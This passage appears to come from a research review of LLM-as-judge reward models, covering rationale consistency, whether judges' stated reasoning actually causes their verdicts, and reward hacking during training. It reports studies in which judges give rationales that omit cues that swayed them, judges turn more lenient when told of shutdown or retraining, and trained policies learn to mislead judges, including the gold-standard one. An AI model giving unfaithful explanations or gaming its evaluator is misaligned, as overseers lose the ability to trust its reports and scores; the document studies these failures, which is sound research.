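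Qwen3-8B scored 73.5 on RM-Bench with verdict-only training and 76.2 with DeCert. Its position-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 48.3% to 52.0%. A Llama model of the same size improved by 3.7 and 3.5 points on the same benchmarks. Any one of these gains could be due to chance, but all four are positive, which is encouraging. Verdict-only training could not use cases in which all eight verdicts were correct, so those models may have learned from fewer pairs, and some of the gain may come from DeCert's extra data.

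The reasons also moved closer to the human reasons from HelpSteer3, with average precision rising from 0.21 to 0.26, even though DeCert never used human reasons in training. Sun and colleagues also edited one response in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fault. The Llama judge's rationale reflected the change in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after it. This shows that the rationale responds to the text it describes, but Sun and colleagues say they have not established that the verdict depends on the rationale.

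Coverage is DeCert's weakest part. DeCert uses GPT-4o-mini to list the important issues, but the model found only 29% of the issues in a set of human annotations, and GPT-4o did hardly better. In another test, the team damaged good rationales. DeCert's overall score dropped noticeably for about 90% of those with invented evidence or a reversed verdict, but for only 67% of those with key reasons removed.

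### Are human reasons the right standard?

Rationale consistency treats the annotators' reasons as the correct ones, but those reasons are incomplete. HelpSteer3 (Wang et al.) asked annotators to justify each choice in 10 to 50 words, which leaves little room for minor or obvious points.

Useful feedback can also be lost when GPT-5 splits the comments into points. In one of the Qwen team's examples, a user insists that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. An annotator noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas. GPT-5 dropped this remark as extraneous, although it was correct, since Douglas Hurd served in Thatcher's cabinet, and would have helped the user.

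The best models' score of about 0.4 is also hard to interpret without a human comparison. The reference list merges comments from several annotators, so a single annotator would probably not give every reason on it. If three annotators give two reasons each and the merged list contains four, each would score at most 0.5. The Qwen team did not measure how well one annotator's reasons match the others', so 0.4 could be close to human performance or far below it.

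#### Different reasons for the same choice

People can also agree on an answer for different reasons. The best evidence comes from language inference, in which annotators decide whether one statement follows from another. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of items, annotators chose the same label but explained it very differently. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), annotators who reasoned in similar ways tended to choose the same label, but choosing the same label was a weaker sign of similar reasoning.

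Even one person can give the same label for different reasons. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), the same annotators judged statements against a text and against an image. The researchers examined 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. Annotators kept their label in 391 clear cases, and in 157 of these (40%) they gave a different reason. This doesn't mean that their reasons were arbitrary, since the evidence was different, but it does mean that a label can have more than one good reason behind it.

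Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a strict comparison could penalise valid alternatives. They consider this problem mostly theoretical because the strongest models rarely fail their test. But Gemini 3 Pro wrote or edited the references, so those models may pass partly because strong language models explain things alike. On the Qwen team's lists, which stay closer to the annotators' comments, the strongest models find only about 40% of the reasons. The difference may be partly because R-Align requires only the decisive points.

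#### Reasons people find afterwards

Annotators may also choose first and look for reasons later. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people who compared pairs of AI responses. In four of each person's 20 trials, the page that asked for a justification presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of these 200 trials.

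One participant chose an answer that used the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information". Some justifications, however, were not invented on the spot and still described the response the person had originally picked.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for HelpSteer3. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, so many of their choices may have been close to random. HelpSteer3 used specialists for code and science, and several people judged each pair.

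A reason found afterwards can still be a good one. If an annotator impulsively picks the Berlin Wall answer with the right date and then notices the mistake in the other answer, the mistake is still real and a judge should find it. So human reasons can be a useful list of faults to look for, even if they don't reliably explain how people decide. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) makes a related point about text classification, where researchers often treat human rationales as a gold standard, although people can fail to identify the words that support their own label.

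#### The model that does the matching

The Qwen team checked its matching model mainly against another model. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gave almost identical rationale consistency scores, with an R² of 0.98 (where 1 is a perfect linear fit). The choice between the two therefore hardly affects the scores, but both could make the same mistakes. The comparison also uses averages over many examples, where individual errors can cancel out, but training rewards each judgement separately and uses a smaller Qwen3 model for the matching to save time.

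Two small tests compare such matching with human decisions. In one, Lai and colleagues had people assess 53 rationales, and Gemini 3 Pro's assessments reached an F1 score of 0.90 against theirs. A grader that approved everything would have scored 0.75 if about 60% of the rationales were acceptable, as Gemini's own figures for this judge suggest.

The other test, from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, used 49 critiques that people had labelled as sound or flawed. GPT-5 mini classified 86% of them correctly when it could compare their main points with the human critiques, and 49% without that comparison. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 73% and 27%. Even incomplete human reasons therefore seem to make a rationale much easier to check, at least for small models like the one DeCert uses to list the important issues.

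## Whether the stated reasoning causes the score

A judge can give the same reasons as human annotators and still have chosen its verdict on other grounds. The usual case for thinking that a generative judge's reasoning produces its verdict has three steps:

1. The judge writes its reasoning before its verdict.
2. A language model generates each token with all the earlier text in view, so the judge has its reasoning in view when it gives the verdict.
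3. Therefore the reasoning produces the verdict.

Researchers often seem to assume that the stated reasoning causes the score. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, for example, Wang and colleagues describe the final label as "derived from the critique". They also see an advantage in generative reward models because writing a critique forces the model to identify what matters in each comparison.

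Step 1 is false for some judges, because developers can ask for the verdict before the explanation, and an explanation that comes after the verdict can't have caused it.

Even when steps 1 and 2 are true, step 3 doesn't follow, because the judge also has the prompt and both responses in view when it gives the verdict:

```
P(reasoning, verdict | prompt, responses)
    = P(reasoning | prompt, responses)
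      * P(verdict | prompt, responses, reasoning)
```

The last term can depend on the reasoning, the responses or both. Suppose one judge favours response A before it writes a rationale, because A is longer. It then writes a rationale in favour of A and names A, but it would give A a 90% probability after any rationale. A second judge could produce identical text, but it gives A a 95% probability after a rationale that favours A and 5% after one that favours B.

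### What the tests can prove

A rationale can be unfaithful because it has no effect on the verdict, or because it has an effect but hides what shaped it. The main tests detect different failures:

| Test | What a clear result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant cue, and check whether the verdict moves and the rationale mentions the cue | The rationale left out something that influenced the verdict | Whether the reasons it did give had any effect |
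| Cut, corrupt or replace the reasoning, and check whether the verdict moves | The verdict depends on the text | Whether the text gives the real grounds |
| Predict the verdict from the model's internal activations before the model states it | Information about the verdict is already present | Whether the model uses that information, and whether further reasoning could still change the verdict |

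The effect of cutting the reasoning short is hard to interpret because the cut also removes information. If a judge loses the paragraph in which it worked out a sum, its verdict may change only because it no longer has the result. According to *CRoS* (2026), a paper on a method for training models to reason more faithfully, a model rewarded for changing its answer after such a cut learns to put less useful information in its reasoning. Its answer then depends more on guessing and changes more easily. A model rewarded for changing its answer after someone inserts a mistake seems instead to explore less and correct itself less often.

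### Cues that rationales leave out

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested six general models with a prompt, none of them trained as reward models. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. Each text came with an invented label, for instance that its author was educated or that it dated from 1950. The team then swapped the labels within each pair and left the texts alone. These are the results for two kinds of label on the stories:

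| Judge | Shift towards "written in 2025" | Rationales that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" | Rationales that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

A shift of 71 means that Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 percentage points more often when that story had the recent date than when the other story had it. None of its rationales mentioned the date.

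Some judges mentioned the labels more often on factual questions. Qwen3-235B mentioned education in 76% of its rationales, and Gemma 3 in 58%. But a rationale can mention a label without stating that it influenced the choice. Qwen3-235B also mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its rationales on factual questions, although those labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. It may have mentioned some labels only to dismiss them.

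Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift as the share of verdicts that change, but their tables give a net difference, in which opposite changes cancel out. If a label changed 20 verdicts in favour of a response and 20 against it, the reported shift would be zero. The large shifts therefore show only the minimum share of verdicts that changed, and the near-zero shifts for gender and ethnicity don't prove that those labels had no effect.

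The prompt also instructs judges to give the selected response before the reason, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning written before a verdict affects it. The experiment does show that judges often explain a verdict without naming something that influenced it.

#### Labels on equivalent summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, used labels on texts of equal quality. Their judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, again prompted and not trained for the task. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so neither deserved to win. The judges saw them under five conditions:

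- without labels;
- with one summary labelled as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older extraction program;
- with those labels swapped;
- with a badge that looked credible but meant nothing;
- with swapped labels, followed by a correction.

The team measured what share of the change in verdicts was towards the summary the label favoured. With the ordinary prompt, which again puts the verdict before the explanation, this was 100% for the original labels and about 0% for the swapped ones. A judge that followed the labels would have scored high in both conditions. These judges may instead have moved towards the same summary whichever labels they were given. The measure also doesn't reflect the size of the change. If a label raised the favoured summary's share of wins from 50% to 51% and no other outcome became more common, the score would be 100%.

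Telling the judges that the labels had been swapped had a larger effect: they changed their verdicts in 76 to 85% of cases. Some of these changes may be a reaction to the correction itself, since the swapped labels had barely changed the verdicts.

Tapwal and colleagues propose a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference:

1. The judge writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It gives no verdict yet.
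2. The notes become fixed, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion using only the notes.
3. The scores add up to a verdict, which the judge justifies by referring to the notes.

With this procedure, only 5 to 22% of verdicts changed after the correction. The procedure also made judges resistant to padding. When the team lengthened one summary with redundant text, that summary's share of wins rose by at most 2 percentage points, compared with 4 to 11 under the ordinary prompt and 9 to 14 under a prompt that merely told the judge to consider the four criteria.

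Ties probably explain part of the improvement. Without labels, judges using Proof-Before-Preference called 82 to 94% of the equivalent pairs a tie, while judges with the ordinary prompt almost never did. A tie is the right answer for equivalent summaries, and a judge that calls a tie before and after the correction has no preference to reverse. The result is weaker evidence about pairs in which one summary is better.

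The procedure also doesn't guarantee that the notes cause the verdict. The published prompt keeps the document and both summaries in view during scoring and only instructs the judge to rely on the notes. Hiding the summaries then would force the judge to get all its information about them from the notes. Even so, a judge that already favoured one summary could write notes that support it.

The results on explanations are harder to trust. For verdicts that stayed the same when labels appeared, Tapwal and colleagues report an average distance of about 0.75 to 0.81 between the two explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculate this distance as (1 - cosine similarity) / 2, so a distance of 0.75 means a cosine similarity of -0.5, which is implausible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. The figures may come from a different measure.

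The paper acknowledges that it tested only summaries and that it reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs. It also describes resistance to cues as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations, since a judge that ignores labels can still give made-up reasons for its score.

#### Telling the judge what is at stake

The judges in a third cue study do reason before giving a verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three prompted models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. Each response appeared four times, each time with a different system prompt. One prompt was neutral, and each of the others described a consequence of the scores: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently shut down, or high-scoring models would be deployed to millions of users.

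One judge was a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful responses from one dataset as unsafe with the neutral prompt, 26.0% with the prompt about retraining and 23.3% with the prompt about wide deployment. The deployment result is surprising because a warning that millions of people will use a model should, if anything, make a judge stricter.

These are the largest effects for that judge on the two main datasets. On the subtly harmful responses from the other dataset, the deployment prompt made it 2.4 points stricter. Gupta and colleagues report average drops of 2.2 to 3.5 points across both datasets, depending on the judge and the prompt, but their detailed results average out to drops of 0.3 to 2.6 points. Overall, the judges seem to become slightly more lenient.

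Gupta and colleagues also claim that the reasoning judge never mentioned the consequences in any of 4,560 judgements, but the published counts for this judge add up to only 3,460. The search method raises a bigger doubt. They searched the reasoning for a list of words and phrases that includes "consequence", "production" and "permanently". Such words should appear fairly often in reasoning about dangerous chemicals or other harmful requests, whether or not the judge is thinking about retraining. A search that finds none of them in thousands of texts may not have been working properly. The study gives decent evidence of a small bias, but its evidence that the bias never shows in the reasoning is weak.

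### Does silence about a cue mean the reasoning was idle?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers infer too much when an explanation doesn't mention a cue. A written explanation compresses a large computation into a few sentences, so it will leave things out. In their view, an explanation that omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful.

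Their experiments use multiple-choice questions instead of judging, and general models instead of reward models. They added hints such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, then looked at cases where the model switched to that answer. With three small models, at least 80% of the explanations in these cases did not mention the hint, which matches earlier studies. They then ran further tests on the explanations that had failed:

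- They replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting in 60%.
- They trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps. For one of the small models, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.
- They sampled the reasoning many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. With hints hidden in metadata or formatting, more samples hardly helped the small models.

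The strongest evidence comes from a method called causal mediation analysis, which separates the effect of a hint that passes through the reasoning from the effect that bypasses it:

```
direct effect   = P(hinted answer | hint, original reasoning)
                  - P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, reasoning written with hint)
                  - P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)
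```

The same calculation would work for a judge. Suppose a judge gives response B a 30% chance of winning. Adding a label that says an expert wrote B, while keeping the judge's original reasoning, raises the chance to 40%, a direct effect of 10 points. Removing the label but inserting the reasoning the judge wrote when it saw the label raises the chance from 30% to 65%, an indirect effect of 35 points. Most of the label's influence then passes through the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions an expert.

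Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had a positive indirect effect for all three small models on all three datasets. The hint therefore had some effect through the reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention it. In a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, so the reasoning seems to have counteracted the hint.

A judge's reasoning can affect its verdict even when it doesn't mention a cue that influenced the judge. But that reasoning may still mislead someone who wants to know why the judge chose a response. Suppose a label with the date 1950 leads a judge to write that a story feels dated, and this remark leads it to reject the story. The remark helped cause the verdict, but a reader would think the problem was the story's style, when the judge would have praised the same style under a label with the date 2025.

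The sampling result doesn't help a developer who reads only one rationale per verdict. If each sample independently had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 samples would have about a 90% chance of including at least one mention, but that developer would still miss the hint 87% of the time. The chance of at least one mention also rises with more samples whenever a mention is possible, so the rise alone can't distinguish incomplete explanations from occasionally honest ones. Zaman and Srivastava answer that random honesty should produce similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the observed growth differed. But honesty may itself vary with the kind of hint, since models may mention a professor more often than a piece of metadata.

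Two technical problems weaken the evidence further. First, the model that checked for mentions was unreliable, because only 36% of the mentions it reported were real and it found only 31% of the real ones. But the results of the dots and forgetting tests held up when the team kept only explanations containing none of the hint's words. Second, reasoning often states an answer before the model gives its final one. Inserting text that already says "so the answer is C" will make C more likely, whatever role the preceding steps played.

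The reply also doesn't apply to the judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* or to the ordinary prompt in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, because their explanations came after the verdict and so couldn't have affected it.

### Looking inside the judge

If a judge's verdict is fixed before it writes its reasoning, its internal state might show this. A language model represents text as lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a stack of layers to produce the next token. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something, such as the verdict, from the activations. They can also change the activations and see whether the output changes.

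Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 open models. One test set, LLMBar, consists of pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The verdicts of 50 generative judges matched the human labels on only 45.6% of these pairs, while probes trained on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. Picking the shorter answer is correct for about 80% of the pairs, so a probe could do well by learning that rule alone. After the team removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels.

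So these judges often had information about the better answer that their verdicts did not reflect. But the probes learned to predict the human label, not the judge's verdict, so their success doesn't show that the verdict was already fixed.

Mukherjee and Sitaram are careful to separate three claims:

- Decodability: a probe can predict the preferred answer from the activations.
- Causal influence: changing the activations changes the verdict.
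- Causal use: the judge relied on that particular information when it reached its verdict.

They provide evidence for decodability and causal influence but say that causal use remains an open question. To test causal influence, they edited the activations of 41 judges during a run. Copying in activations from a different run typically began to change the verdict 58% of the way through the layers, but they could read the verdict directly from the activations only from about 91%. Being unable to read a verdict at a given layer therefore doesn't show that none is forming.

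The edits also located some biases inside the judge. Switching off a small set of components reduced position bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for randomly chosen components. Such a bias can affect the verdict without the judge writing about it, which may be why rationales rarely mention cues.

These percentages refer to layers, which a model passes through for every token. They don't show when a judge decides during a long rationale. The judges in this study apparently gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning first, so the results don't show what reasoning would have changed.

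#### One judgement, several output formats

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) examined why a judge model's judgment can depend on the format in which it has to answer, in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "no" when asked a yes-or-no question about whether they were similar.

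The team traced which internal connections mattered for ratings and for yes-or-no answers in five prompted models. They found a shared part, which they call the latent evaluator, and separate parts near the end that turn its result into a rating or a label. To test this, they copied the evaluator's activations from a prompt that deserved a top rating into a classification prompt that would normally produce a negative answer. If the evaluator carries the judgement, the answer should become positive. These are the percentages of answers that did:

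| Model | Sentence similarity | Logical inference | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1 | 4.0 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not available | 4.2 | 22.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50.0 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.8 | 0.7 | 5.3 |

The transfer works almost perfectly in Qwen2.5-7B but usually fails in the other models. Feldhus and colleagues think it fails because the parts of the model that produce the output do not respond to a pattern taken from a different kind of prompt. As support, they cite other experiments in which a smaller, targeted change to the same parts did affect the output. But they concede that the transfer could also fail because the evaluator itself differs between formats.

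In at least some models, then, a judgement exists internally before the model puts it into words, and putting it into words can distort it. They leave for later work whether a written rationale also follows the judgement and can distort it, or is part of how the judgement forms.

### A substitution test from law

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) studies legal decisions rather than reward models, but it offers a useful example of how to test stated reasons. It tests the common assumption that a verdict depends on the law it cites, using seven open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters.

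One test on human rights cases kept the facts fixed and changed which article of the European Convention the model had to apply. For example, if prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent, this may well violate Article 8, which protects private life, but it doesn't obviously involve the torture or inhuman treatment that Article 3 prohibits. A model that applies the articles should be able to reach different verdicts on the same facts.

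They also reworded the question without changing its meaning, to find out how often a verdict changes for no good reason. Each figure in the table comes from about 30 cases:

| Model | Named the article | Verdict changed with the article | Verdict changed with the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 33.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 31.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 58.6% | 23.3% |
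| Llama 3 8B | 80% | 40.7% | 14.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 36.7% | 16.7% |

Changing the article had more effect than changing the wording, so the article mattered. But the model named the article almost automatically, partly because the prompt required it, so the naming is almost no evidence of whether the verdict depends on the article.

A verdict that stays the same isn't always a mistake, because a case may violate both articles or neither. The cleanest comparison uses only cases where the correct answers differ. In a test on confidentiality agreements, the correct answers differed in 12 of the 30 cases. A model that applied the clauses correctly would have changed its verdict in all 12, but the models did so in only six to eight.

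Another test shows that a substitution can mislead without such a check. The team replaced the name of a precedent in American court opinions with "Doe v. Roe" and asked which legal rule the precedent stood for. The models changed their answers in at most 21.7% of cases. But the text around the name stayed the same and probably contained enough to identify the rule, so a careful lawyer might not have changed the answer either.

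Sadhu and colleagues also tried to find out when the models reach their verdicts. At the end of each sentence of reasoning, they read the model's current leaning from its activations, and they defined the moment of commitment as the point after which this leaning no longer changed. In the human rights cases, no model committed before it first named the article. This is weak evidence that the models consider the law before deciding, because they usually named the article in their opening sentence, and the first reading came at the end of that sentence. The team acknowledges that the method could hardly have detected an earlier commitment.

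The main limitation here is that the team changed the law in the prompt, not in the model's reasoning. Their results show how much the verdict depends on the question, but not whether the question affects the verdict through the written reasoning.

### Evidence on trained reward models

None of the studies of cues, output formats or legal verdicts tested a judge trained as a reward model. Mukherjee and Sitaram included nine scalar reward models, but those write no reasoning. The reasoning judge in *Context Over Content* was trained for general reasoning rather than for judging.

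Training could make a judge's reasoning more or less faithful than a prompted model's. Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to correct verdicts, so it could make the verdict depend more on the stated reasoning. Imitating a teacher model could do the opposite if the teacher was given the answer before it wrote its reasoning, as happened for about a quarter of RM-R1's examples. The judge would then learn to write reasons that fit a verdict already chosen.

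There is some evidence that writing out their reasoning affects the verdicts of trained judges. On JudgeBench, the larger judge in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* gave a different verdict after reasoning in about 44% of cases. This shows that the reasoning as a whole had an effect, but not that the specific reasons it stated changed the verdict.

*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) describes a replacement test on a generative reward model. This model reasons in a compressed form, as a sequence of internal vectors instead of words. The researchers used 398 pairs of responses and worked as follows:

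1. They changed one criterion in the rubric so that it favoured a particular response. As a control, they also made a version of the rubric that only changed the wording.
2. The model produced its compressed reasoning under each version.
3. They put the original rubric back into the evaluation prompt and combined it with reasoning produced under another version.
4. They measured the model's preference after each tenth of the reasoning.

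When the model both reasoned and judged under the changed rubric, the log-odds of the favoured response rose by an average of 4.58, enough to turn a 50% preference into 99%. When only the reasoning came from the changed rubric, information about the new criterion still affected the verdict. The evaluation prompt was the same in both cases, so that information must have come from the reasoning, which means that this model's reasoning influences its verdict.

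But nobody can read the vectors, so the test doesn't concern stated reasons. The vectors might contain a comparison of the responses under the new criterion, or little more than a decision to prefer one. Ordinary written reasoning has the same problem if it names the winner before the verdict, because the judge can copy that conclusion and ignore the rest.

A replacement test on written rationales would therefore have to remove any sentence that names the winner and change one reason at a time. In the earlier example about the Berlin Wall, the experimenter could leave both responses unchanged and change "B gives the wrong year" to "B gives the right year". Rewording the original sentence without changing its meaning would show how often the verdict changes by chance, as in the legal study.

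If the verdict moved to B much more often after the false sentence than after the reworded one, the stated reason would have mattered. If it stayed with A, the result would be harder to interpret, because the judge might never have used the reason, or it might have detected the error by rereading the responses. To separate these explanations, the experimenter could hide the responses after the judge has written its rationale, so that the verdict has to come from the rationale. But this would test a different judge from the one developers use, which can always refer back to the responses.

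## What happens when a model is trained against such a judge

A policy trained on a judge's scores learns to raise them, whatever they are based on. This makes training a harder test of the judge than a benchmark, whose responses are fixed and usually resemble the ones the judge learned from. During training, the policy keeps writing new responses, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, whether they were good or the judge overrated them.

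Suppose a judge overrates a kind of response that makes up 1 in 1,000 of a policy's outputs. A test set of 700 responses has about an even chance of containing none, so the flaw would hardly affect the judge's measured accuracy. But a training run that samples 8,000 responses per step would produce about eight of them each time. Each would tend to score above the others in its group, so the policy would learn to produce more of them. Before long, most of the responses the judge scores could be of the kind it overrates.

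### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a policy raises its reward without getting better at the task. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define it by splitting a judge's score into three parts:

```
judge's score  = true quality + bias + noise

reward hacking = average bias rises during training
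                 while average true quality stays flat or falls
```

The bias is the amount by which the judge systematically overrates a response. The definition of hacking is fairly strict. If a policy's true quality rises by 1 point and the bias rises by 3, most of the gain in the judge's score comes from bias, but the policy isn't hacking by this definition.

Nobody can measure true quality directly, so Wang and colleagues gave a judge a known bias. The judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, scored responses against a rubric, and responses with a certain feature, such as particular words or self-praise, earned a bonus of 0.5. The team then used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter policy in eight runs, one for each combination of four features and two datasets. In six runs, the policy learned to add the feature, and its total reward kept rising while its score without the bonus stalled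 or fell.

The policy took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting the bonus. It started sooner when the feature already tended to occur in good responses, perhaps because training was making such responses more common anyway.

The damage was easy to miss on a general benchmark. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and two of the hacked policies scored 3 to 4 points lower. But on Arena Hard, where a language model compares responses, those two policies scored 10.5 and 10.7, about the same as the 10.6 of the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena Hard evaluator happens to favor the behavior these policies had learned.

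### Reasoning judges and a gold standard

In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason are harder to hack. They followed a design that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had used in 2023, in which a stronger model stands in for the truth:

1. GPT-OSS-120B reasons at length about responses to user requests and scores each from 0 to 9. Its scores count as correct throughout the experiment, so it is the "gold standard".
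2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learn to predict these scores from about 164,000 examples. The judges without reasoning imitate only the scores. The reasoning judges imitate the gold standard's reasoning as well, and then train by GRPO with a reward based on squared error.
3. Each judge serves as the reward model for three policies, built on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They train by GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, on prompts that the judges haven't seen.
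4. The judge and the gold standard both score the policies' responses to 1,000 further prompts.

The same gold-standard model supplies the judges' training labels and the final scores. A policy that scores well with its judge should therefore also score well with the gold standard, unless the judge has learned the gold standard's preferences imperfectly.

After training, the judges' scores agreed closely with the gold standard on a static test of 738 examples. Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100, was 87.8 for the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, 85.9 for the 4-billion reasoning judge and 89.3 for the 8-billion reasoning judge. Reasoning had clearly helped most of the Qwen3 models before this training, but it made little difference afterwards. A developer choosing from these figures might well prefer the 14-billion judge without reasoning to the 4-billion judge with it.

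Training gave the opposite result. Most policies eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 from their own judge, whether or not that judge reasoned. With judges that didn't reason, the policies' gold-standard scores rose at first and then dropped severely. Larger judges delayed the drop but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

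Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak than those trained with its non-reasoning counterpart, but they also got worse as training went on.

#### What the successful policies had learned

When Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the successful policies had learned to write responses that mislead judges, including the gold-standard judge.

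This undermines the conclusion that reasoning judges produce better policies. GPT-OSS-120B is a language model with its own biases. A judge without reasoning seems to have flaws that GPT-OSS-120B doesn't share, so a policy that exploits them gets lower scores from GPT-OSS-120B. A reasoning judge that closely imitates GPT-OSS-120B may also copy its flaws, in which case exploiting them raises the scores from both judges. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of judge errors in reinforcement learning, similarly describes the reasoning judges as having moved the hacking to the gold judge.

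The experiment supports the claim that reasoning judges pass on the gold standard's preferences more completely than non-reasoning judges do. That would be valuable if the gold standard were hard to mislead, but here it made the hacking harder to notice. A developer who checked the policies with GPT-OSS-120B would have caught the hacking in those trained against non-reasoning judges, but would have seen only improvement in those trained against reasoning judges. Some of the slow early gain may have been genuine, but only human ratings at different stages of training could settle that.

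Checking with a different evaluator doesn't necessarily help, because the policy may mislead that one too. The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6 on the creative-writing part of Arena Hard, as judged by GPT-4.1, while DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 89.2. On hard prompts, the Llama policy scored 39.1, slightly above Qwen3-32B. The Qwen team used the same benchmark to show that rewarding a judge's reasons leads to better policies. Nothing suggests that their policies misled the evaluator, but a high score on Arena Hard can't rule that out.

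#### Why agreement didn't predict the outcome

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out what caused the difference. In one variant, they trained the reasoning judges with GRPO alone, without distillation. In another, they gave a non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt, written by GPT-OSS-120B, both during the judge's training and when it scored the policy.

| Judge | Agreement with gold standard | Policies' scores from gold standard |
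|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fall |
| 4B, reasoning, GRPO only | 85.1 | Fall |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Fall |
| 4B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 85.9 | Rise |
| 8B, reasoning, distillation and GRPO | 89.3 | Rise |

Training against the judge with the highest agreement in the table led to hacking, while training against one of the lowest did not. Agreement on a fixed set of ordinary responses is apparently a weak predictor of how a judge will score the unusual responses a policy finds. *Checking the Checkers* similarly describes a checklist judge that is less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models but produces better policies when used for training.

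Before the 14-billion-parameter judge had any training on the gold standard's scores, rubrics from the gold standard raised the judge's agreement with it from 41.7 to 60.9. After that training, the rubrics added only 1.9 points and the policies still hacked the judge, so the rubrics were no substitute for the gold standard's reasoning.

The judges trained by GRPO alone also wrote out their reasoning, but the policies trained against them did no better than those trained against non-reasoning judges. Access to the gold standard's own reasoning seems to have made the difference. This is consistent with the distilled judges having copied the gold standard's flaws, because a judge that imitates only scores has less to copy from. But distillation may also have made the judges more robust in other ways.

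#### Reasoning effort

GPT-OSS-120B can reason at low, medium or high effort. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on its reasoning at each level:

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Agreement with gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 tokens | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 tokens | 86.0 |
| High | 982 tokens | 89.3 |

Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high rewards fastest and hacked the judge most severely. Those trained against the medium-effort judge got better scores from the gold standard, especially the Qwen2.5 policy, but on average they still scored below those trained against the high-effort judge.

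Liu and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort is crucial for training stronger policies. "Stronger" again means stronger according to GPT-OSS-120B, which the policies trained with the high-effort judge had learned to mislead. The judges also differed in their training data, not only in how long they reasoned. The low-effort judge had 125,000 examples, about 40,000 fewer than the others, because the team kept only those on which the gold standard gave the same score at low effort as at high effort. These were probably easier examples, since a few dozen tokens of reasoning were enough to reach the same score.

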